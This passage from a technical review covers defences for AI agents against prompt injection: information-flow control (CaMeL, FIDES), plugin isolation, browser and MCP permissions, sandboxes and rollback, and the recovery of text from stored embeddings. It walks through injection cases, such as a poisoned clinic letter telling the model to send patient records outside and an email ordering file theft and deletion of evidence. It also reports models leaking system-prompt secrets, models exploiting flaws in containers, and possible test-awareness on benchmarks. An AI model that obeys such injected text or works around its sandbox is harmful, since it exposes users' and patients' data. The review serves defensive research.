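All 12 of those defences rely at some point on the judgement of a model that has read the hostile text. Simon Willison proposed a dual-model pattern in which the model that chooses the actions does not read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the pattern. A planning model takes the user's request and decides which plugins to call. Ordinary code stores whatever the plugins return in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names. If the task requires reading a stored letter, the code passes it to a second, quarantined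 model that has no plugins. That model's answer goes into another variable, which the planner can pass to a plugin without seeing the contents.

An injection in the letter can no longer choose a plugin, but it can corrupt the data the planner passes to one, for instance by making the quarantined model return the wrong email address. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a check on that data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes the design. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each plugin call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call based on its contents and the tags.

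### A poisoned letter in CaMeL

Suppose the pharmacist asks the assistant to find out which blood thinner the cardiology clinic recommends and to email the clinic to confirm it. The clinic's letter contains hidden text telling the model to send the whole patient record to an outside address, which it also presents as the clinic's own. The privileged model might write this program:

```
letter  = find_letter(patient, "cardiology")
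drug    = ask_quarantined("Which blood thinner?", letter)
address = ask_quarantined("The clinic's email address?", letter)
send_email(to=address, text=drug)
```

1. The privileged model writes all four lines from the pharmacist's request, before anything has opened the letter.
2. The interpreter fetches the letter and tags it. Its source is an outside clinic, and its permitted readers are the hospital's staff and that clinic.
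3. The quarantined model reads the letter, and the hidden text may well take control of it. But it can only return values. It returns the right drug and the attacker's address, and the interpreter gives both values the letter's tags.
4. The instruction to send the whole record has no effect because no line of the program does that.
5. Before the last line runs, the hospital's policy checks whether the recipient is a permitted reader of the text. The attacker's address is not on the list, so the interpreter refuses the call.

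If the letter had contained the clinic's real address, the policy would have allowed the email. A stricter policy could refuse any recipient taken from an outside document. This would be safer when the hospital's address list contains an error, but the pharmacist would have to type in the genuine address by hand.

CaMeL would not detect the error if the hidden text made the quarantined model name the wrong drug, because the tag correctly lists the letter as the drug name's source and the pharmacist is allowed to see that name. A hospital would still need someone to compare the answer with the original letter.

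*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) runs a similar exercise with a poisoned email and a CaMeL-style planner. The injection could not change the subject or body of the outgoing message, and the recipient's address, which came from the email, stayed marked as untrusted. The paper also proves a form of noninterference, meaning that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value the program treats as trusted. As with Goguen and Meseguer's definition, the guarantee holds only if the system is described accurately. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that some Python features, such as control flow that depends on errors, are awkward in a security mechanism, and recommends a purpose-built language for the plans.

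### Labels and rules in FIDES

CaMeL writes its program before anything has read the documents, so it is awkward to use when the next step depends on what they say. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the planner chooses each step after the previous one. Every piece of data has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a list of permitted readers. Data made from several sources is trusted only if all the sources are, and only people who may read every source may read it. For example, if Anna, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and David another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

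A plugin call with real consequences, such as a payment, can go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced it. A call that sends data out can go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

In an ordinary agent, one outside email would make the whole conversation untrusted, and the first rule would block most of what followed. FIDES therefore hides a plugin's result in a variable, but only if showing it would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The planner can also ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer. If the pharmacist wants a follow-up appointment booked whenever a letter asks for one, the planner needs only a yes or no. A hostile letter can cause the wrong answer, but a yes or no can't carry a new instruction to the planner. The hospital would have to decide whether it can tolerate the occasional false booking.

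Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which covers data that goes directly into a call. This guarantee is weaker than noninterference, because someone who can see which calls the agent makes might still infer something from them, and the proof does not cover timing. Full noninterference would have ruled out almost any outgoing call after the agent had read something confidential.

### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

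Costa and colleagues tested agents on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no rules, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the rules on, none succeeded against FIDES or the two simpler agents. This result is partly due to the set-up, because they labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A hospital could not label its data this way because it would not know in advance where attacks will appear.

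The rules also blocked legitimate work. FIDES completed 59 percent of the office tasks, compared with 75 percent for the ordinary agent without rules, and 52.5 percent of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8 percent. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the first rule forbids. Other failures came from the planner mixing up its variables, and a better model made fewer of these mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, up from 41 percent with GPT-4o.

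*AutoDojo* (2026) gives more recent scores for CaMeL. The attack figures in the table are for AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Attacks that succeed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 6.9% | 1.8% |

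GPT-4o-mini completed about 60 percent fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it, but GPT-5.4-mini completed only about a third fewer. *AgentSys* (2026) also found that CaMeL stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini and more than halved its usefulness. Some of the few successful attacks against CaMeL in the table may be scoring errors, since Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo sometimes counts an attack as successful after the rules have blocked it.

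Some models now do as well without CaMeL. In *AutoDojo*, Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence completed 70.2 percent of tasks, and 0.3 percent of fixed attacks and 1.8 percent of *AutoDojo*'s generated attacks succeeded against it. The *Meta-SecAlign* paper reports that GPT-5 completed 80.4 percent of tasks with an attack success rate of 0.2 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro completed 92.8 percent with an attack success rate of 2.3 percent.

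*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested a multi-agent version of the AgentDojo benchmark, and none of 949 injection attempts succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.5. The paper warns that this result does not show immunity, because stronger adaptive attacks have worked on every frontier model tested at large scale. It also suggests that a model may recognize AgentDojo as a security test and behave more cautiously, even on harmless tasks. Low attack success rates on such a well-known benchmark probably understate a model's vulnerability somewhat.

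### Plugins that close when the model reads untrusted text

A developer can apply part of this idea without an interpreter. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat USA security conference, Brauchler argued that a model should be trusted only as much as the least trusted text in its input. The application labels every source of text and withdraws plugins as less trusted text enters the input. The hospital's assistant might start with access to the calendar, email and patient records, then lose all three once it loads a letter from another clinic, much as David C's rule about dropping privileges requires.

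The assistant would then be of little use for the rest of the conversation, so Brauchler recommends splitting the work between two models. A low-privilege model reads the untrusted text and returns only a value that cannot contain an instruction, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. In the talk's example, that model reads product reviews and returns the ID of a raincoat. The privileged model, which never sees the reviews, uses the ID to prepare a purchase for the customer to confirm. At the hospital, the low-privilege model could return an entry from the official drug list.

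Brauchler works for the security firm NCC Group and gave examples from its work but no success rates. Costa and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much less useful an assistant becomes when it loses its plugins, because their ordinary agent behaves much like one when the rules are switched on. Enforcing the rules cut its completion rate from 75 to 37 percent on office tasks and from 93.3 to 20 percent on messaging tasks. It had no such effect on travel tasks, which mostly needed plugins that the rules still allowed.

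### Secrets and access rules in the system prompt

Developers sometimes put a password in the system prompt for the model to use and tell the model not to reveal it. The password is then part of the text the model uses to compose its answers, and only the model's training prevents it from repeating the password.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences with an automated attacker that learned from its failed attempts over hundreds of rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with their default safety settings, leaked every secret in their prompts. Gemini and GPT-5.4 did so within 10 rounds, while Claude took longer. Across nine defence configurations and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before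 the user saw it, prevented all leaks, over 15,000 attacks.

Such a filter is useful for a system prompt that the developer would rather keep private. It is safer to leave passwords out of the prompt altogether and use a credential proxy like Maiti's. The same goes for credentials in settings files, especially if outside content can alter those files.

Access rules should also stay out of the system prompt. A line saying that only psychiatrists may open psychiatric notes might do no harm if it leaked, but it relies on the model to enforce the rule, so a user who convinces the model of a false identity gets the notes. Brauchler recommends keeping the authorization mechanism out of the model's input and running every plugin call through the user's own login session. The document store then refuses a student nurse's request even if the model has accepted a false identity, which also prevents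 the confused-deputy problem that Hardy described.

### The case for training and the case for enforcement

Chen and colleagues point out in *Meta-SecAlign* that a trained defence adds no computation after training. It also needs no policies, which matters to a hospital that may have no one able to write them. The newest AgentDojo scores support using a trained defence, and so does *INFUSE* (2026), which tested agents that type commands into a computer's shell. In those tests, training with Meta-SecAlign gave measurable protection, but a gate modelled on CaMeL did not. The gate checked only the final commands and left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model, so the result is stronger evidence against partial copies of CaMeL than against the full system. The paper limits its conclusion to this adaptation.

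Training only makes attacks less likely to succeed, which is the argument for enforcement. Costa and colleagues argue that banks and hospitals need rules that hold whatever the model does, and Jing and colleagues likewise favour boundaries enforced by the system's structure over ones that depend on prompts. Training against hostile instructions may also miss attacks that contain no such instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), injected instructions succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against an agent with no added defence, while planted false data succeeded 49.1 percent of the time. A detector that caught about a third of the injected instructions caught none of the false data. CaMeL cannot recognize false data either, but its policies can stop an agent from using a value in an outside letter to choose where to send an email.

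Enforcement works only where the system tracks the data. When each agent in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* had its own copy of CaMeL, a few attacks still succeeded, all because the data lost its tags when one agent passed it to another. Keeping the tags on data as it moved between agents stopped every attack in the test.

Better designs may also reduce the loss of usefulness. In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a compiler checks each piece of code the model writes before any of it runs. The code can use only the plugins and data that the surrounding program makes available to it. LACUNA solved 76.0 percent of 392 customer-service and similar tasks, about the same as an ordinary agent, though this benchmark measured usefulness and included no attacks.

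The hospital has good reason to combine trained models with outside rules. It can reasonably rely on a well-trained model for a summary that a pharmacist will compare with the original letter. Email and record exports justify strict rules, even if those rules block some requests, because a single successful attack could expose a patient's information. Staff could approve the blocked requests by hand, but Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of too many approval prompts, and an attacker can also try to trick the approver.

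## Experiments on sandboxes for plugins and model-written code

CaMeL and FIDES control which plugin calls go ahead, but not what the plugin's code does once it runs. If the hospital's dose calculator came from a dishonest supplier, a legitimate call can start a program that reads other patients' files. Coding agents have the same problem with code the model has just written. Researchers have built sandboxes for both cases, at levels from a single web request to a whole virtual machine. The designers mostly tested their own sandboxes, and some also wrote the attacks.

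### A separate model for each plugin

In an ordinary assistant, all plugins share one model's input, so one plugin's text can affect how the model uses the others. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) instead runs each plugin in a "spoke" with its own process, model instance and memory. Spokes can exchange messages only through a central hub.

The hub has a planner, a memory and an operator. The planner is a language model that chooses plugins for each request. The memory holds the user's conversations with all the plugins. The operator passes the messages. It and the operator in each spoke are ordinary code, so hostile text in a message can't make them break the rules.

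Suppose the pharmacist asks the assistant to email a stored policy document to a colleague.

1. The hub's planner picks the email plugin and notes that it will need help from the document plugin.
2. The hub starts the email spoke and gives it the request, plus any stored data it needs if the pharmacist agrees.
3. The email spoke's model works out that it needs a file. Its operator asks the hub for that function without learning which plugin provides it.
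4. The hub replies with the format for the request, the format for the response and a temporary identifier.
5. The email spoke fills in the request, and the hub relays it once the pharmacist consents. The document spoke's operator checks the format before its model sees the message.
6. The document comes back the same way, and the pharmacist must also approve the email before it goes out.

The pharmacist can give permission once, for a session or permanently, but cannot give permanent permission for an irreversible action such as sending an email. If a spoke's request does not fit the hub's original plan, the hub adds a warning to the permission dialog. The planner works from the user's request, reviewed plugin descriptions and the hub's own memory, so a hostile document has little chance to influence the plan.

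The isolation around each spoke is fairly light. Each runs in a separate process with a system-call filter, limits on processor time and memory, and network access only to the plugin's own domain. The spokes share the host's kernel, as containers do.

### Attacks on IsolateGPT

Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with VanillaGPT, a system they built with the same features but no isolation. Both used GPT-4. The comparison used 1,598 attacks. Of these, 1,054 came from InjecAgent, a benchmark by other researchers, and they added 544 that tried to steal data stored in the system.

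Against VanillaGPT, 20.2 percent of the attacks succeeded. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6 percent reached a permission dialog, always with a warning. The test did not measure how people respond to these warnings, so it doesn't show how many of those attacks would succeed. Users who click "allow" out of habit might stop none of them.

The added attacks were a weak test, since at most 5.6 percent of any type succeeded even against VanillaGPT. Wu and colleagues attribute the low success rates mainly to the benchmark's prompts, which were written for a system that stored data under the same descriptions as the plugins did.

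They also wrote four case studies:

- **Ride fares.** A malicious ride-hailing plugin told the model to add $10 to a competitor's fare. VanillaGPT did so. IsolateGPT reported both fares correctly, because the instruction reached only the malicious plugin's own model.
- **Stolen documents.** A hostile email told the assistant to send out private files from Google Drive and delete the evidence. VanillaGPT complied, but IsolateGPT needed the user's permission to reach the files.
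- **Medical details.** A travel plugin asked for personal information. VanillaGPT gave it the user's history of heart surgery, which the user had shared earlier with a medical plugin. In IsolateGPT the user could refuse, but then had to type in the booking details by hand.
- **Conflicting instructions.** With a fiction-writing plugin and a symptom checker both installed, VanillaGPT answered a complaint of fatigue and pain partly with a story. IsolateGPT used only the symptom checker.

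The medical and fiction cases had no attacker. A shared context alone caused the harm, so isolation can help even when the hospital trusts every supplier.

IsolateGPT is not designed to prevent attacks within a single plugin. If a hostile email takes over the email spoke's model, that model can still misuse the mailbox, although the pharmacist must approve anything it sends.

### What the extra models cost

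Both systems completed every task that needed one plugin or several separate ones, and 95 percent of those in which plugins had to work together. The tasks came from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications, and some were very simple. In one set, each of 26 plugins typed a different letter of the alphabet.

| Kind of query | Number of queries | Average time, VanillaGPT | Average time, IsolateGPT | Increase |
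|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plugin | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One plugin | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several plugins | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several plugins working together | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

Wu and colleagues report that the overhead was under 30 percent for about three-quarters of the queries. That figure depends heavily on the mix of queries, since 42 of the 103 used no plugin. The pharmacist's request to email a document belongs in the bottom row, where the average time doubled.

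Nearly all of the delay came from extra work by the models, which had to plan in both the hub and the spokes and search their memories. Each spoke also started from nothing, whereas a working system could keep spokes running between requests. IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run on a sample of a tenth of the queries. The tests used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model would probably be faster and cheaper, but it would still have to do the extra planning.

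### Rules for a browser agent's web requests

Some agents use websites as a person would, by clicking and typing. Security rules for clicks are hard to write because a click at the same place on the screen might open a message on one page and delete it on another. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, found that when they stopped an agent from going directly to a site, it got there by another route. They therefore moved the check to the requests the browser sends to the website, since an action with a lasting effect has to reach the site's server.

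ceLLMate is an extension for the Chrome browser. It relies on a website's developers to publish a list that matches web requests to actions, such as adding a comment, along with a set of ready-made policies. A language model reads the user's task, but no webpages, and chooses the fewest policies that would allow it. The user confirms the choice, and the extension then enforces it for the whole session. A policy can also limit how many times the agent does something. Without such a limit, a rule allowing purchases under $50 would let the agent make two purchases of $49.

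Three recent models chose the right policies for at least 94 percent of the tasks in each category. On shopping tasks with details such as a maximum price, they got both the policies and the details right 81 to 97 percent of the time. If the hospital used ceLLMate with a web-based records system, such a mistake could give the agent more access than it needed, and a busy pharmacist might not notice it when confirming.

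Meng and colleagues considered the existing benchmark, WASP, too easy a test of ceLLMate's security. Even without ceLLMate, fewer than 17 percent of WASP's attacks succeeded against OpenAI's o1, and fewer than 7 percent against the other models they tried. They instead wrote scripts that carried out 12 of WASP's attack goals directly on GitLab, simulating an attacker with full control of the agent. ceLLMate blocked all 12.

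This is good evidence that the barrier does not depend on the model's resistance to prompt injection. But the policy in force allowed the agent only to read and write GitLab issues, and each of the 12 goals required some other action. Meng and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent could still post a harmful comment. ceLLMate also does not cover WebSocket connections, which many sites use for live updates, and it adds no protection where a site's list of actions is incomplete.

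### Permissions for MCP servers

An MCP server is a program that offers plugins through MCP. Many run on the user's own machine with all of the user's permissions. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) gives these servers a permission system modelled on Android's. Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the general abilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user approves particular folders and web addresses. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that can access only those folders, with a firewall that allows connections only to those addresses.

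Few developers are likely to write manifests unprompted, so Bühler and colleagues had language models generate them from the source code of 296 popular servers. They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers and received only 21 verdicts, 17 of them favourable, which they report as an accuracy of 80.9 percent. They also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and 96.5 percent of the individual entries matched the generated ones. Most of the mismatches were permissions missing from the generated manifest, which would break a feature but not help an attacker.

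For their attacks, Bühler and colleagues used one malicious server they wrote themselves, four servers from other researchers' dataset and ten from a public security challenge. Their own server tried to steal a login key. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it anywhere, and in the full sandbox it could not read the key.

AgentBound reportedly prevented nine attacks. It stopped servers that contacted unapproved addresses or tried to change files outside their folders, but it could not stop an attack that stayed within the permissions. In one such attack, the description of a server that supposedly told the time contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different plugin. AgentBound did not block this because the time server did nothing forbidden and the payment plugin was allowed to make payments.

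Bühler and colleagues confined the plugin's code but left its description in the model's shared input. IsolateGPT stopped the malicious ride-hailing plugin by keeping its description away from the models that run other plugins, so it might also stop the time server. AgentBound gives the user closer control over which files a server can open. The hospital could reasonably use both, running the dose calculator's code in a container and putting its description in a separate model's input.

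### Undoing an agent's changes

A sandbox has to let an agent change some files, and the agent may damage them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access. In 41 of them, the sandbox was poorly suited to the work. Some sandboxes blocked software tests or builds, and users turned them off because of repeated requests to rerun commands without protection. Others worked as designed but still let the agent delete project files it had permission to edit.

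Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a staging area. The agent sees the edited files, but the originals stay as they were until the user accepts the changes. YoloFS also saves snapshots, so the agent can check what a command did and go back if something went wrong. Users can add and adjust access rules as the agent works, so they don't have to write a full set in advance.

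The group tested YoloFS on 11 of its own tasks with hidden side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the job, but they remained in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time both with and without YoloFS, but they interrupted the user less often with it.

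Staging allows files to be restored, but it can't undo a leak, such as when a malicious software package reads a password and sends it to an attacker. Zhong and colleagues therefore combine staging with permission checks on sensitive files.

An agent may have a Python session open with a large project loaded. If the sandbox restores only the files, the session's memory no longer matches the disk. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) restores the files and memory together. It saves the files by freezing the current layer of the file system and adding an empty layer on top for new changes. It saves the running program by keeping a paused copy from which it can quickly start another. The copies share memory until one of them changes something.

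DeltaBox is fast because memory and files change little from one step to the next. In software repair tests, an average step altered 12.2 percent of the program's memory and about 0.005 percent of the file data. Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with E2B and CubeSandbox, which save and restore whole virtual machines.

| System | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |
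| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |

DeltaBox saves the sandbox's state while the agent waits for the model, so saving doesn't delay the agent. This matters most for agents that try many solutions and return to earlier points. In such searches, E2B spent 41.5 percent of its running time on saving and restoring, and CubeSandbox spent 46.3 percent.

Part of the speed comes from weaker separation. DeltaBox runs inside a Firecracker microVM, but all the alternatives an agent explores in one task share that machine and its kernel. If malicious code took over the kernel, the hospital could not rely on a rollback inside the same machine to remove it. DeltaBox is therefore better suited to undoing an agent's mistakes than to cleaning up after an intrusion. Dong and colleagues tested its speed and whether it restored files correctly, which are the properties that matter for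 undoing mistakes.

### Checks before each call

An application can also refuse a dangerous call before any code runs. Rashidi describes one such system, the Open Agent Passport, which applies fixed rules to each call instead of asking a model to judge it. Under a strict policy, the attackers' success rate fell from 74.6 percent to zero. The designers assume that the attacker has not compromised the program that enforces the rules.

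A zero attack success rate doesn't show how useful the agent remains, because a policy that refused every call would achieve it too. A check before the call covers only what the model requests. If the pharmacist legitimately calls a malicious dose calculator, the check will let the call through, and only a sandbox can limit what the calculator's code does.

### Start-up time and slowdown

Most published performance figures come from a product's developers or from researchers with a competing design. They also come from different machines and workloads, so they show roughly how much overhead each kind of barrier adds but can't be used to rank them.

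| Barrier | Measured cost | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Container around an MCP server | 90 to 430 ms longer to start; then 0.3 to 0.6 ms per operation | AgentBound's designers |
| gVisor | 2 to 5 ms per new network connection; sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower | Maiti, an operator |
| Firecracker microVM | Under 125 ms to start | Firecracker's developers |
| Whole microVM, restored from a saved state | 425 to 644 ms | DeltaBox's designers, testing E2B and CubeSandbox |
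| Browser extension that checks web requests | 7 to 15% longer to load pages; about 25 MB of memory | ceLLMate's designers |

A virtual machine's measured start-up time depends heavily on when the measurement ends. When Dong and colleagues restored a machine with E2B, 61 percent of the time was spent waiting for the agent inside to respond after the machine had resumed. A hospital should therefore measure the time until its plugin can answer a request, which may be much longer than the time the machine takes to start.

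For an assistant like the hospital's, these delays are tolerable. A new container for each session would add less time than a single model reply took in Maiti's measurements. IsolateGPT's doubled response time would be more noticeable, but it came from the additional model calls. The delay from a container or microVM is therefore a weak reason to run untrusted plugin code without one.

### Docker's sandbox and the one in Claude Code

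Docker sells a sandbox for coding agents. According to Docker's *Security model*, each agent runs in a microVM with a separate kernel and its own copy of Docker's container engine. The agent has full administrator rights inside the microVM, so it can install whatever it needs. A proxy on the host adds credentials to outgoing requests, as in Maiti's design, and blocks connections to destinations not on an allowlist.

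Local MCP servers run outside this boundary, on the host and with the host's permissions, and Docker advises users to treat them as trusted. If the hospital put its agent in a Docker sandbox but installed the dose calculator as a local MCP server, the sandbox would contain the agent but not the outside supplier's program. The hospital would need something like AgentBound for the calculator.

Harmful code can also leave the sandbox through the project folder. In Docker's direct mode, the agent edits the user's real files, and some of these, such as build scripts, may later run on the host. Changes to Git hooks, small programs that run automatically when a developer uses the version-control system Git, are easy to overlook because they do not appear in Git's usual list of changes. Docker also has a mode that gives the agent a private copy to work on, but the user still has to review the changes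 before running them.

Sandboxes can also share a store of skills, which are instructions and scripts that agents reuse. The store is read-only by default. If a user lets one sandbox write to it, that sandbox can change what an agent in another sandbox later does.

Pirch and colleagues call this kind of product a wrapper, because it puts an existing agent inside a secure environment instead of rebuilding the agent. Their findings support using an outside barrier, because in all four agents they examined, the code that enforced file-access rules ran with the same privileges as the code that processed input, so an attacker who took over one could interfere with the other. One of the four, Nvidia's NemoClaw, was a wrapper, which suggests that adding an outer layer does not automatically fix this problem.

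Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a lighter sandbox that restricts which files a shell command can access. Zhong and colleagues describe it as optional and based on Bubblewrap, a Linux program that isolates processes with namespaces. Like a container, the sandbox shares the host's kernel, but it needs no separate virtual machine, which makes it convenient on a developer's laptop.

Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files are outside this sandbox. Claude Code carries out those operations itself under separate rules, which include asking the user before it changes a project file. The user therefore has to keep two sets of rules consistent. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports across several products, and in 77 of them, rules for built-in tools failed to cover shell commands. The sandbox is also optional, and users who don't turn it on rely on approval prompts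 and filters that match the text of a command.

Neither product's sandbox checks whether an agent's memories are true. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentKernel* that execution sandboxes, including Anthropic's, leave an agent's long-term memory exposed to hostile text. If the hospital's assistant saved a false note from a referral letter on Monday, it could still act on that note on Friday in a new sandbox. They propose their own system to address this, but the problem exists whether or not their system solves it.

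Configuration also matters. In a test that Rashidi describes, capable frontier models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had deliberately put in containers.

### The missing comparison

Rashidi's July 2026 review found that researchers almost never compare isolation and permission systems on a shared benchmark. The results for IsolateGPT, ceLLMate and AgentBound can't be compared directly either, because ceLLMate's 12 blocked scripts and AgentBound's nine prevented attacks involved different attackers with different goals, and IsolateGPT's 7.6 percent measures permission dialogs, not successful attacks.

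A useful comparison would run the same malicious plugins against each design and combinations of designs. It could include the time server that got past AgentBound, to test whether IsolateGPT stops it. It would also need ordinary tasks and real users, since a design that blocks more attacks may do so by refusing more work or by showing more warnings than people will read.

Rashidi also found that no isolation paper in the review had retested its defence with the kind of automated bypass search that defeats most command denylists. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks broke prompt-injection defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks, so the sandbox results may also be too favourable.

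## Experiments on recovering text from stored vectors

A sandbox around the dose calculator does not protect data that leaves the hospital some other way, such as in a stolen backup of the vector database. The backup can expose text even if it contains only embeddings and no passages. Since 2023, researchers have recovered a good deal of the original text from embeddings, which many developers have assumed are safe to store or share because no person can read the numbers in them.

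### Why an embedding is not a one-way hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a text into a short string, and changing one letter of the text changes the whole string. Someone who has the hash of a diagnosis can test guesses against it, but a wrong guess doesn't reveal how close it was.

Developers train an encoder, the model that produces embeddings, to give similar texts similar numbers, because search depends on this. An attacker can therefore see that "the patient takes warfarin" lies closer to the stolen vector than "the patient takes the bus", and can improve the guess from there.

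An embedding also has more than enough bits to encode a short text. GTR-base, an open encoder used in many of these experiments, produces 768 numbers, or 24,576 bits at the usual 32 bits each. A text of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 needs only about 480 bits. Researchers had to test whether the encoder keeps every word, because capacity alone does not prove that it does.

### Guess, embed, compare and correct

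Let *E* be the encoder and *v* the stolen vector. The attacker looks for the text *x* that maximizes the cosine similarity

cos(*E*(*x*), *v*) = *E*(*x*) · *v* / (‖*E*(*x*)‖ ‖*v*‖)

which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treat a similarity of exactly 1 as confirmation that the attacker has found the original, because different texts almost never share an embedding. Trying every text is out of the question, since there are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible texts of 32 tokens.

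The Vec2Text method assumes that the attacker can embed any text with the same encoder that produced the stored vectors. This is realistic because many applications rely on the same few public encoders.

1. A first model, trained on millions of texts and their embeddings, guesses a text from *v*.
2. The attacker embeds the guess.
3. A second model receives *v*, the guess, the guess's embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a corrected text.
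4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 50 times, keeping the candidates closest to *v*.

One test sentence gave a German glass artist's date and place of birth. The first guess had the wrong date and town, with a similarity of 0.85. By the fourth round, the text matched the original exactly, including punctuation.

Vec2Text exactly recovered 92 percent of Wikipedia passages that had been cut to 32 tokens and embedded with GTR-base. Recovery depended heavily on feedback from the encoder. In a separate comparison without the search over several candidates, 50 rounds of correction recovered 52.0 percent of texts when the attacker embedded each guess and 4.2 percent when the attacker did not. Seputis, Li and colleagues repeated the main test with the released model in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) and recovered 94 percent.

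Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2Text on 32-token extracts from clinical notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' names with fake ones. It recovered 26 percent of the extracts exactly but 89 percent of the full names. It did worst on specific medical terms. A thief might therefore learn patients' names more reliably than what treatment they had.

Even text with little meaning can be recovered from its embedding. Seputis and colleagues embedded leaked passwords with an OpenAI encoder and recovered 36 percent of the easy ones and 4 percent of the hard ones. Each password was embedded on its own, so the result does not show how often a password could be recovered from the embedding of a longer document.

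### Why short texts are easier

An exact match requires every token to be right. If a method got each token right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would recover about 72 percent of 32-token texts but 28 percent of 128-token texts. The vector is also the same size for every passage, so a longer passage has fewer numbers per word.

With OpenAI's older text-embedding-ada-002 encoder, Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9 percent of 32-token texts exactly, but only 8.0 percent of texts that averaged 81 tokens. The longer texts still had a token F1 score of 84, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures the overlap between recovered and original tokens regardless of order. An attacker who recovers that many of the words will usually know what the passage is about.

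Part of the drop may come from how the researchers trained the attack. Seputis and colleagues found that Vec2Text works best at the length it was trained for. A version trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered 4.8 percent of the 32-token texts. Morris and colleagues did not test anything longer than 128 tokens, although many applications embed much longer passages. If the hospital stores passages of 500 tokens, exact recovery looks unlikely, but names could still leak. Staff questions are short, so a cache of their embeddings would be an easier target than the embedded policy documents.

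Newer commercial encoders are vulnerable too. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) ran Vec2Text on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds of correction and one candidate at a time. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 24.5 percent of general instructions and 47.4 percent of health-related ones, ignoring differences in capitalization and stray spaces. For Mistral's encoder, the figures were 18.5 and 31.6 percent.

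The health-related texts were prompts that people might type into a chatbot, not clinical notes, and many may have followed a common pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack without the vector for comparison, so some matches may owe more to familiar phrasing than to the embedding. Training the attack on the OpenAI encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which an attacker could rent.

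### Attackers with less access

Vec2Text needs millions of training examples from the hospital's own encoder. Later methods need less, though most recover less as well.

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, trained a text generator on the attacker's own encoder, using public text. The attacker then needs a few texts whose embeddings from the hospital's encoder are known. If *V* holds those embeddings, one per row, and *A* holds the attacker's embeddings of the same texts, the attack finds the matrix *W* that minimizes

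‖*VW* − *A*‖²

Multiplying a stolen vector by *W* turns it into one the attacker's generator can decode. Ordinary least squares gives *W* in one step, with no further training.

With 1,000 known pairs, the reconstructions scored 38 to 46 out of 100 on Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. An attack with a single pair, which the paper describes as partially successful, scored about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors, so one leaked pair gives an attacker very little. A thousand pairs may not be hard to find, because the hospital's database probably includes published guidelines. If file names are stored next to the vectors, the attacker can use them to match the vectors to the public text.

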